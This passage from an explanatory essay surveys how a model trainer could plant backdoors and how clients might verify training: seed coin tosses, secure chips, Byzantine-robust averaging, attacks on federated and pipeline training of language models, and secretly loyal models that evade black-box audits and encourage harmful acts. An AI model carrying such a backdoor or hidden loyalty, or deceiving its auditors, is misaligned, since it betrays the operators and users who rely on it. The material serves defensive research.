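3. The trainer repeats this with a quarter of the examples, then an eighth, and so on, starting each time from the previous result and with a heavier penalty.

The verifier checks that the gradient is small after each phase and that the noise is genuine. The phases use a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the *n* examples, so this takes only about *n* gradients in total. The fastest known training methods can need around *n*^1.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 60,000 examples, that is about 15 million gradients to train and 60,000 to verify. If the loss has no sharp bends, *n* gradients may also be enough for training. The verifier then saves work on the noise, checking about 16 random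 numbers per weight instead of 60,000.

For a logistic regression on a dataset about that size, certification took about 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous method. Certification uses fewer gradients and random numbers than training, but it takes longer because a gradient inside a proof takes vastly more computation than an ordinary one. Bell and colleagues found that training time was insignificant next to the time spent on the proof.

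A deep network's loss doesn't have a single bowl-shaped minimum, so the shortcut doesn't work for deep networks. A small gradient would show only that training had reached some point where the loss is nearly flat.

### Correct steps, planted numbers

None of this stops a trainer from planting the Fourier-feature backdoor, because it changes only the random numbers and leaves every training step correct.

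Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that even a trainer who only picks the random seed, the short number from which a program generates its other random numbers, may be able to bias the model. They therefore ignore the training steps and prove that the finished model is close to the mathematical optimum. Like the method of Bell and colleagues, this requires a convex problem. It also wouldn't expose the Fourier-feature backdoor. Fitting the output weights can be a convex problem, but the planted vectors are part of that problem's definition, so the backdoored model can be exactly at the optimum.

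A seed limits what the trainer can plant, provided that a standard public generator expands it and the proof covers that expansion. The trainer can then only try different seeds and keep the best. Suppose one random vector in ten lies close enough to the layers that a given backdoor key needs. If all 1,000 hidden units need such a vector, the trainer would have to try about 10^1000 seeds. Milder manipulation is still possible, because someone who tries a million seeds can get a one-in-a-million outcome.

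Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that they are properly random, or several parties generate them together.

The first and simplest is for the bank to send Snoogle a random seed and for Snoogle to prove that it used that seed. The bank should wait to send the seed until Snoogle has committed to the code and data, since otherwise Snoogle could adapt them to the seed. This protects the bank but not a regulator or a customer who distrusts the bank. If the bank supplied the full list of random vectors instead of a seed, the bank could even plant its own backdoor.

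Honest sampling is hard to prove because no test can establish that a particular string is random. A fair coin is as likely to produce a hundred heads in a row as any other specific sequence of a hundred tosses. A proof can show only that the trainer correctly turned certain random bits into, say, normally distributed numbers, and the bits must still come from a source the trainer doesn't control. Bell and colleagues certify their noise this way and suggest a trusted public source of randomness for proofs that anyone should be able to check. In their experiments, certifying one normally distributed number took about a quarter as long as certifying a gradient. A random layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units contains 784,000 such numbers, so certifying it would take about as long as certifying 196,000 of those gradients.

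### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

The third remedy goes back to 1981, when the computer scientist Manuel Blum worked out how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin over the telephone. If the bank and Snoogle each simply announced a random string and combined the two, whoever spoke second could choose a string that produced any result they liked. They can prevent this with a commitment:

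1. Snoogle picks a random string, say 10110010, and sends the bank a hash of it.
2. The bank picks its own random string, say 01101100, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals its string, and the bank checks it against the hash.
4. Both compare the strings bit by bit and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result is 11011110.

Snoogle fixed its string before seeing the bank's, and the bank chose its own without knowing Snoogle's. If either chose at random, every result is equally likely. Real strings need to be much longer, for instance 256 bits, because the bank could hash all 256 possible eight-bit strings and find Snoogle's before choosing its own.

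One remaining weakness is that Snoogle learns the result in step 2, before the bank does, and can pretend that its computer crashed if it doesn't like the result. Each fake crash gives Snoogle another draw. The contract should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed audit, or at least allow very few repeats.

The method extends to any number of participants, who all commit before anyone reveals. The bank could include a regulator and a consumer group, and the result would be random as long as one of them was honest and nobody dropped out. Since the result is only a short seed, the process takes a few seconds even for the largest model. It requires by far the least work of the protections described here, and without it, even a computationally demanding proof of training would still let the trainer plant a backdoor this way.

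### The order of the data

A program also uses random numbers to decide which examples go into which batch. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could slow or stall training, and even plant a backdoor, by changing only the order of the examples.

The backdoor works because each update depends only on the gradient of the current batch. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of poisoned examples would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient. Training on that batch moves the weights in roughly the same direction as the poisoned batch would. Every example is genuine and correctly labeled, so someone who inspects the dataset finds nothing wrong.

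To prevent ordering attacks, the proof has to cover the order of the training examples as well as show that they all came from the committed dataset. In one version of Akgül and colleagues' protocol, a shared seed determines every batch, and the verifier can work out which examples belong in each. Another version hides the choice of examples and proves only that they come from the dataset and meet certain quotas. That hidden choice would also have to follow from a seed that the trainer didn't pick. The same joint coin toss can supply that seed, along with the starting weights and any other random choices during training.

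### Chips that sign what they ran

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one kind of "trusted computer", which can issue a certificate that a given program produced a given output from a given input.

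Issuing such a certificate is called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key. The chip hashes the program when the enclave loads it. After the run, the chip signs this hash together with the hashes of the data and the finished model. The bank checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the agreed training program. It can also encrypt its loan applications so that only the enclave can read them.

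The chip does the training once, with no equations or proofs, so the overhead is small compared with that of a cryptographic proof. The enclave can also take part in a coin toss for the seed. The main technical limitation has been scale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the secure modes of graphics chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

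Petrie and colleagues go further and propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out. Guarantee processors could sign statements about what their AI chips did and combine them into a statement about a whole cluster, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. They could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training jobs that don't have a licence.

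The proposal is mainly about agreements between countries that don't trust each other. But a device that can verify which training techniques a rival used could presumably also verify that a trainer used the agreed code, data and seed. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that nobody has to take the manufacturer's word for it, and the supply chain to be open to monitoring by all parties. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

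### The trainer holds the chip

An enclave works well against an intruder who breaks in over the network, or an insider who has an administrator's login but no physical access to the machines. But a malicious trainer has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to open the server and attach equipment. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their protections to withstand physical attacks.

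A stolen signing key is worse than a single leaked secret because Snoogle could use it to sign a certificate that passes verification for any model, without running the agreed program. The manufacturer can revoke a key it knows to be stolen, but Snoogle has no reason to report the theft.

The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose is meant to solve this problem, even when the attacker is a government. If its sensors detected an attempt to open it, the device would immediately wipe the secret keys from both chips, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Until such enclosures exist and have survived serious attempts to break them, a client has to prevent physical access in some other way. The client could, for instance, have the trainer rent machines in a building that a third party owns and guards.

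Clients can also combine the methods. Akgül and colleagues suggest using secure chips to control access to the data and settings, and cryptographic proofs to verify the arithmetic. A trainer who extracted a chip's key could then lie about the settings but would still have to do the arithmetic correctly. Adding the chips doesn't reduce the computation the proof requires, so the combination makes sense for fine-tuning but not yet for training a large model from scratch.

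## The case for splitting the training among several parties

Cryptographic proofs and secure chips leave one trainer in charge of the machine and make cheating easier to detect. The alternative is to split the training so that no single party can write the final weights. Suppose Snoogle were one of 20 companies that each compute part of every update and keep their own copy of the model. If Snoogle edited its copy of the finished classifier, that copy would differ from the other 19. This approach would not require a proof system or a tamper-proof chip, but enough of the companies would have to be honest.

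Training like this already works for fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet, with anyone free to join. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a few machines run by the organisers trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Whether pooling scattered hardware makes a backdoor less likely depends on how the participants combine their work.

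### One worker can set the average

Training with workers and a parameter server is called data-parallel because each worker has a copy of the whole model but only a share of the data. Its weak point is the plain average the server takes in each round.

Suppose five honest workers calculate gradients for one weight of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7, which add up to 5.7. A sixth worker can make the average 10 by sending 6 × 10 − 5.7 = 54.3. In general, one of *n* workers can force any average *t* by sending *n* · *t* minus the sum of the other gradients.

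The same calculation works for every weight at once, so a single worker can choose the whole update and therefore the whole model. It doesn't need to see the other gradients. If it wanted an average of 10 and guessed that the other five would each send 1.0, it would send 55 and get an average of 10.12.

Weighting the workers differently doesn't help. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no linear rule (a fixed weighted sum of the gradients) can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. If the corrupt worker's gradient has weight *λ*, the worker can take the result it wants, subtract the others' weighted sum, divide by *λ*, and submit that as its gradient. The server could prevent this by setting *λ* to zero, but only if it already knew which worker was corrupt.

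### Krum

The server could instead use the single gradient that is closest to all the others, measured by the sum of squared distances. This works against one corrupt worker but fails against two. Suppose a seventh worker, also corrupt, joins the example and sends 10. That is the average of all seven numbers, and the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 10. The first corrupt worker made this possible by sending 54.3, which pulled the average away from the honest workers' numbers.

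Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, called Krum, ignores distant gradients:

1. The server assumes that at most *f* of the *n* workers are corrupt.
2. For each gradient, it calculates the squared distance to every other gradient.
3. It adds up only the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these, which gives the gradient's score.
4. It updates the model with the lowest-scoring gradient and discards the rest.

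With seven workers and *f* = 2, each score covers the three nearest neighbours:

| Gradient | Sent by | Squared distance to all others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Honest worker | 2,961 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | Honest worker | 2,923 | 0.14 |
| 1.1 | Honest worker | 2,910 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | Honest worker | 2,898 | 0.30 |
| 1.7 | Honest worker | 2,838 | 1.10 |
| 10 | Corrupt worker | 2,356 | 226 |
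| 54.3 | Corrupt worker | 16,093 | 7,549 |

Krum picks 1.0. At most one of a corrupt gradient's three nearest neighbours here is also corrupt, so at least two are honest, and Krum can pick the corrupt gradient only if it is close to them.

Krum guarantees that the update points in roughly the right direction on average, provided that *n* is greater than 2*f* + 2 and the honest gradients agree closely. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with seven workers, two of them corrupt, an honest gradient's typical error has to be below about a seventh of the true gradient's length. The numbers in the example are too spread out to meet this condition, although Krum still works on them. With 100 workers, 40 of them corrupt, the limit is about a hundredth. Workers can reduce the error by using larger batches, but halving it takes four times as many examples. The condition also gets harder to meet late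 in training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best performance.

Later versions of Krum tolerate any number of corrupt workers below half, which *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls the optimal threshold. If half the workers were corrupt, they could all send the same false gradient, and the server couldn't tell which half was honest. The protection weakens well before that point. In *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the error bound is proportional to 1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), where *f* of the *n* workers are corrupt. With 100 workers, this factor is about 1.1 if 10 are corrupt and 25.5 if 49 are.

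### Replacing the central server

Krum runs on the central server, which is still a single point of failure. Blanchard and colleagues assume the server is reliable, and suggest the standard remedy of running several copies that agree on every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues object that the copies would need several rounds of messages per step, with each message as large as the model.

Their own system lets the servers drift apart a little:

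1. Each server collects the workers' gradients, combines them with a robust rule, and updates its own copy of the model.
2. Each worker fetches the model from only one server, and switches to another in the next round.
3. The worker checks that this model is close to the one it predicted from its own gradient, and that the gradient hasn't changed unusually fast for the distance the model moved. If either check fails, it tries the next server.
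4. Every so often, the servers exchange their copies and combine them with a rule that ignores outliers.

The system needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* corrupt ones, plus an honest majority of workers. With four servers and seven workers, it can therefore tolerate one corrupt server and three corrupt workers. In the experiments, it lost about 5% of accuracy and took about 24% longer to converge than ordinary training. It also assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

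A client who downloads the finished model from one server is trusting a single machine again. The honest servers' copies may differ slightly, so the client can't rely on comparing hashes. Instead, the client could download all the copies and take the median of each weight.

### Attacks that stay within normal disagreement

An attacker can plant a backdoor without causing the large deviations in training that robust rules are meant to prevent. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a minority of corrupt workers can stay within the normal range of disagreement between honest ones and still take control over many rounds. When 20% of workers were corrupt, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained under Krum, a robust rule, fell by 66%.

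They also tested two other rules. Trimmed mean drops the values furthest from the median for each weight and averages the rest, and Bulyan combines this with Krum. In the backdoor experiments, 12 of 51 workers (24%) were corrupt, which all three rules should tolerate. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of the picture. The results, in per cent, were:

| Rule | Backdoor success, handwritten digits | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
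|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6%. Plain averaging did best because the 39 honest workers diluted the corrupt updates. This is a weak reason to use it, since one worker can control a plain average, and a stronger version of the attack reached 100% against it on the digits.

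### Participants with private data

Defence is harder in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or other participants train on their own private data and send in only the updated model. The server can't check what data went into an update. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by rare but natural inputs. One made a classifier label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks. The attack needed only 0.5% to 1% of participants to be malicious.

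Krum sometimes strengthened the attack, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the malicious one. It also never selected the honest participants who had correctly labelled pictures of the same planes. A robust rule rejects unusual updates, including those from honest people with unusual data. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update. This protects privacy but makes a rule like Krum impossible, since it has to compare individual updates.

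Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, where detection means deciding whether a network ever disagrees with a correct reference function. A method that could always do this efficiently could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known efficient solution. This is a worst-case result, so a detector might still work on every network that real training produces. The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues are more worrying for a client because they cover models drawn at random from a malicious trainer's procedure. In one respect, though, detection is harder in practice than Wang and colleagues assume, because no real client has a perfect reference function.

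### One participant in a language model

More recent attacks on language models need only one malicious participant. In *Ghost in the Cloud* (2026), Tang, Tang and colleagues studied training spread over several sites, with a server that filters out updates that perform badly or produce harmful answers. Across three language models with safety training, the malicious participant planted a trigger that worked 80% of the time, while the server's detection rate was 7%.

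Large models often don't fit on one participant's machine, so projects such as Agora split the model as well as the data. In pipeline training, each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next participant. According to *Agora*, one advantage is that no single party ever has the complete weights. This makes the model harder to steal, but each participant can still tamper with the layers it holds.

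Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested a backdoor attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model divided into four stages. The attacker controlled one of the two middle stages during fine-tuning on financial conversations, and never saw the prompts or the model's answers. The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% after the same fine-tuning without an attack. The backdoor still worked on over 60% of the requests after safety training, and performance on the financial task hardly changed.

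The attacker needed the original model's weights and had to know which layers it held, but participants in an open project would normally have this information. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset. Even so, *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, seems right to warn that dividing a model can create a false sense of safety.

Robust averaging can't protect a stage that only one participant computes, because there is nothing to compare its results with. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each stage to several workers and places trusted verifiers between the stages. The verifiers compare each worker's output with a running average and exclude workers whose output deviates too far from it. The method worked for models with up to 4 billion weights and in systems of up to 176 workers. It requires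 honest verifiers, honest first and last stages, and an honest majority of workers in every other stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it against sabotage and found that it catches strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. A backdoored stage that behaves almost normally without its trigger would probably count as a weak attack.

### Can honest updates wash out a backdoor?

Honest participants may undo the damage from these attacks. Networks tend to lose behaviours they are no longer trained on, so a backdoor can fade during later honest training. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a defence based on this effect. A client picks one trainer at random for each training step. Malicious trainers train in the backdoor when picked, and honest ones gradually erase it.

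Let *p* be the chance of picking a malicious trainer and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of picking an honest one. If it takes *π* + 1 honest steps in a row to erase the backdoor, then it lasts on average

*A* = (1 − *q*^(*π*+1)) / (*p* · *q*^(*π*+1)) steps.

The malicious trainers then need *R* steps to plant it again. If planting takes *τ* malicious steps, *R* is between 1/*p* and 1/*p*^*τ*, depending on how much of their progress an honest step undoes. In the long run, the backdoor is active for a share *A*/(*A* + *R*) of the time.

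In the experiments, Seddik and colleagues estimated *τ* at 2 and *π* at 27. If 90% of trainers are honest, *A* is about 181 and *R* is between 10 and 100, so the backdoor would be active between 64% and 95% of the time. Forgetting alone is therefore a poor defence against a backdoor that is quick to plant and slow to fade.

The experiments agree. Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps of training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They then added spot checks on 10% of the steps, using a checker that detects 90% of malicious updates. Each time the checker caught a trainer, the client became less likely to pick that trainer again:

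| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defence | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Honest updates only | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Honest updates and spot checks | 7.20% | 80.06% |

The checks added only 2.76% to the computation, assuming each takes 30% as long as a training step. Nearly all of the improvement came from the checks and penalties, and very little came from absorption alone.

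These settings also seem unlikely to produce a rate as low as 7.2%. The checker would catch at most about 450 malicious updates on average, or nine per malicious trainer. If each catch cuts a trainer's weight in the random draw by 20%, as described, the malicious trainers would still do at least 12% of the steps at the end. The backdoor takes two steps to plant and survives 27 honest ones, so that share should be enough to keep it active most of the time. Someone should repeat the experiment before a client relies on the result.

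The defence also assumes that malicious trainers don't know when training will end, since otherwise they could wait and poison the last few steps. But the trainers know the recipe, and many recipes lower the learning rate on a schedule that reveals how much training remains. The client should therefore always check the last steps, as with replay checks. Honest updates would not remove a signature-checking circuit. The client's own machine also picks the trainers and runs the checks, which Seddik and colleagues acknowledge is still a single point of failure.

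### How many corrupt parties an attack needs

Suppose each company has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A client who hires one trainer faces a 5% risk. A client who splits the work among 20 faces a risk that depends on how many corrupt companies the attack needs:

| Corrupt companies needed | Chance that at least this many of 20 are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
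| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 90 million |

Splitting lowers the risk only if the attack needs at least four of the 20 companies. With plain averaging, or a pipeline in which each company has a stage to itself, one company is enough, and the risk rises from 5% to 64%. An attack like Baruch and colleagues', which used 24% of the workers, would need five companies. If fewer than ten companies are dishonest, the honest majority is guaranteed to keep training on course, but nobody has shown that it also prevents backdoors.

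These figures also depend on the companies failing independently. If there were a 1% chance that someone had tampered with software they all use, the risk would stay at 1% or more. An intruder can also look for the companies with the weakest security.

Krum tolerates up to *f* corrupt workers, even if they collude. But it is hard to know how many parties there really are. In an open project, one person can register hundreds of machines under different names, so 330 machines may belong to far fewer than 330 people. Covenant-72B scales each participant's update towards the median size, which stops anyone from dominating with one huge update, but someone with many accounts can still submit many updates. A central validator also decides which updates to include, so participants have to trust it.

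Testing each participant separately can also miss collusion. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines attackers who each poison a different stage of a language model's later training. Attacks that looked negligible individually could succeed together. One backdoor planted in the first stage largely disappeared during an unpoisoned second stage, but another planted in the second stage survived into the third.

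Splitting the training is therefore most useful when the client chooses the data and a few identified companies, with different owners and separately managed systems, supply the computing power. The companies can then repeat some of each other's steps, which catches small deviations that a robust average would let through. For a small model like the bank's, it would be simpler for several companies to repeat the entire run and compare the results. An open network of anonymous volunteers with private data is likely to be riskier than a single reputable trainer, unless someone the client trusts checks the volunteers' work.

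## What a verified training run still cannot rule out

Replays, proofs, secure chips and split training can all show that a training run followed its specification, but not that the specification was safe.

Suppose the bank has no machine learning experts and lets Snoogle design the whole loan classifier. Snoogle adds 300 invented customers to the training data, all of whom requested an amount ending in 37 and repaid on time. It includes this dataset in the specification, then trains the model exactly as specified. The cryptographic proof is valid, and an auditor and 20 independent companies who repeat the run all get bit-for-bit identical weights. The classifier has still learned to favour amounts ending in 37.

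Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that verification is harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, and they left that case to future work.

### What a reviewer can find in the recipe

The obvious remedy is for Snoogle to disclose its data, code and settings for independent review. A proof or a full replay of the training run makes that review much more useful, because it ties the delivered model to the files the reviewer read. Otherwise, Snoogle could hand over a clean dataset and train on a different one. The files are also easier to read than the model's weights. If the training script adds a signature check to the model, the reviewer can ask why.

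A reviewer who reads the whole training recipe can still miss a backdoor. Snoogle's recipe might contain a fixed table of random-looking numbers for the network's first layer. If Snoogle drew them from the "Gaussian pancakes" distribution behind the Fourier-feature backdoor, it could publish the full specification, follow it exactly, and keep a working backdoor.

Something similar happened in cryptography. In 2006, the American standards agency NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that relied on two fixed constants. A year later, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Programmers who followed the standard faithfully reproduced this weakness. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

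Reviewers should therefore reject any random-looking constant that the recipe's author can't explain, and ask for numbers from a joint coin toss instead.

### An owner with no client

A laboratory that trains its own model has no client to set the specification, and outsiders see only what it decides to publish. A zero-knowledge proof protects the privacy of the bank's customers, but here it would hide the data that outsiders need to review. As a compromise, independent reviewers could read the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish a signed statement containing the data's hash. A proof of training on data with the same hash would then show that the finished model was trained on the data they reviewed.

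An owner could want much more than a few loan approvals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models that advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model.

A secret loyalty can be much less predictable than an ordinary backdoor, which links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. Forethought's paper *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that loyalties differ in what activates them and in how much freedom the model has once they are active. A coding assistant with a narrow loyalty inserts one particular flaw when it sees a password, while one with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help its principal in every task and decide for itself how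 to do so.

According to Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, although government officials or foreign adversaries might also introduce secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would design the one after it, and so on, until loyal systems ended up in the military.

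Even if each training run were verified, a backdoor could still pass from one model to the next. If last year's model wrote the data or code for this year's, a valid proof shows only that the new model was trained using that data or code. A reviewer would also have to ask which model produced it and who had reviewed that model.

### How real the threat is

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to make this threat a priority. They argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation might deal with a loyalty that a company discloses, but that a secret loyalty is designed to avoid all three and so needs a technical defence. Their agenda has five parts: build test models with known loyalties, measure how well existing defences work on them, find out which attacks are feasible, protect the systems that monitor other models, and develop ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

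As evidence, they mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and users could see the searches in Grok's displayed reasoning, so this case is weak evidence about whether someone could hide a loyalty on purpose.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, considered basic backdoors already technically feasible. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but that this might soon change. Experiments so far have tested only narrow loyalty.

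### Five levels of auditor knowledge

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty by talking to it. They made loyal versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user with extreme views wants to do something that would help a certain politician, the loyal model encourages the user to take harmful action. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

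In new conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The auditors tried five ways to get a confession. They asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of a supposedly private note, dropped the chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. The table shows the percentage of 150 attempts that succeeded, depending on what the auditor knew:

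| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. As level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5. Everything | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The unmodified Qwen models scored 0% at every level.

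At level 3, the auditors knew when the model's loyalty would appear but not which politician it served, and they still got no admission that counted. Strict scoring may explain part of this, because the model had to name the politician, the condition and the harmful behaviour. A vague hint that something was wrong scored zero.

Even the low percentages at level 4 are useful to auditors, who can make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3.3% chance of success, 150 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one confession, and one confirmed confession is a good reason to investigate. An auditor with 25 suspects could make 150 attempts for each, or 3,750 in total, which a program could do quickly.

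That plan looks less reliable for three other loyal models with 7 billion weights, whose training data contained a smaller share of loyal examples. Even with the politician's name, the auditors got one confession in 150 attempts from two of these models and none from the third.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with the model it is auditing. At the first four levels, Petri's scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from the unmodified ones. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. These percentages are imprecise because each model had only 20 conversations, but they show that an auditor needs an unmodified model for comparison, which an owner's customers usually don't have.

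In January, Forethought had guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models available then. The Qwen results are evidence against that guess, at least for narrow loyalties in small models. A broad loyalty might be easier to catch because it would affect more conversations, or harder if the model could recognise an audit.

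Auditors with access to the weights might do better. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this, but they write in their conference abstract that white-box auditing and monitoring of the training data are likely needed alongside conversation.

### What the training data gave away

Monitoring the data worked better than questioning the model. For each of the three diluted datasets, Lamerton and Roger asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning):

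| Share of loyal examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Loyal examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor did not need to be told which politician the loyalty was to, or even to look for a loyalty. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 loyal examples, so it gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. The numbers are tiny, but one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

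A real attack could hide its malicious documents among far more harmless ones. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. In each of the three samples, the monitor also gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2%. If it performed equally well on a million conversations that included 250 malicious ones, it would flag about 100 of those and over 20,000 harmless ones. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person about four months. A laboratory could manage that, but not for a dataset with billions of documents.

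A secret loyalty may need more than 250 examples. Lamerton and Roger found that the one they instilled needed far more data than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which gives a monitor more to find. But they warn that someone could write training data that looks innocent to a monitor. Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could become fond of the United Kingdom from a dataset even after a filter had removed every explicit reference to the country. This was only a fondness, and nobody has shown that such data can produce a loyalty that plans ahead.

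### Whether defenders have the advantage

Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that secret loyalties will become a serious risk, probably within a few years. He also thinks they are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. He gives five reasons, most of which are weaker when the attacker owns the model.

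Defenders who know how someone might instil a loyalty in a model can instil one themselves, study any traces, and look for the same traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because there may be no traces to find. The backdoor proofs show that a tester can know the whole method and still be unable to detect the result. But nobody has such a proof for loyalties in ordinary language models.

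Defenders can also monitor the people who might plant a backdoor. Banerjee expects attackers to use an AI to do the technical work, so at some point a human has to tell it what to do in more or less plain language. A company that logs and reads these instructions could catch a disloyal engineer, but it would have more trouble catching its own chief executive. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, partly because senior people at a laboratory can bypass its monitoring.

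Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same principal, so a government could give the same task to models from three companies and look for disagreements. This sensible precaution doesn't require any owner's cooperation, but it helps only if a model's loyalty to its principal affects that task and the other models are good enough to notice. Banerjee himself thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest.

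Catching an attacker once may be enough, because a company can fire a researcher who planted a loyalty in the model and then train it again. Misalignment, by contrast, might return in the next run. Banerjee acknowledges that a state's agents are harder to remove. If the company's owner is responsible, someone outside the company needs the authority to act.

Finally, defenders can list the suspects. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states. Including every insider with access to the training systems adds 500 to 2,000 more. The Qwen experiment suggests that such a list would help, because the auditors began to get confessions once they knew the politician's name.

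However, the auditors also need to guess the conditions under which a loyalty appears. Testing 25 principals under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search computationally prohibitive. A large laboratory could probably run 50,000 conversations, but a small outside auditor might not be able to, and nobody can be sure that the right condition is among the 100.

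Banerjee adds that an attacker who plants a loyalty halfway through training has to make sure later training doesn't erase it. This makes the attack harder for an intruder, but an owner also controls the later training and can plant the loyalty again whenever it fades.

### The software that does the training

A safe specification can still produce a backdoor if the software that carries it out is corrupt. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why reading the source code isn't enough to rule this out. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks logins. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can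 then delete the tricks from the source code, and they will remain in the compiler.

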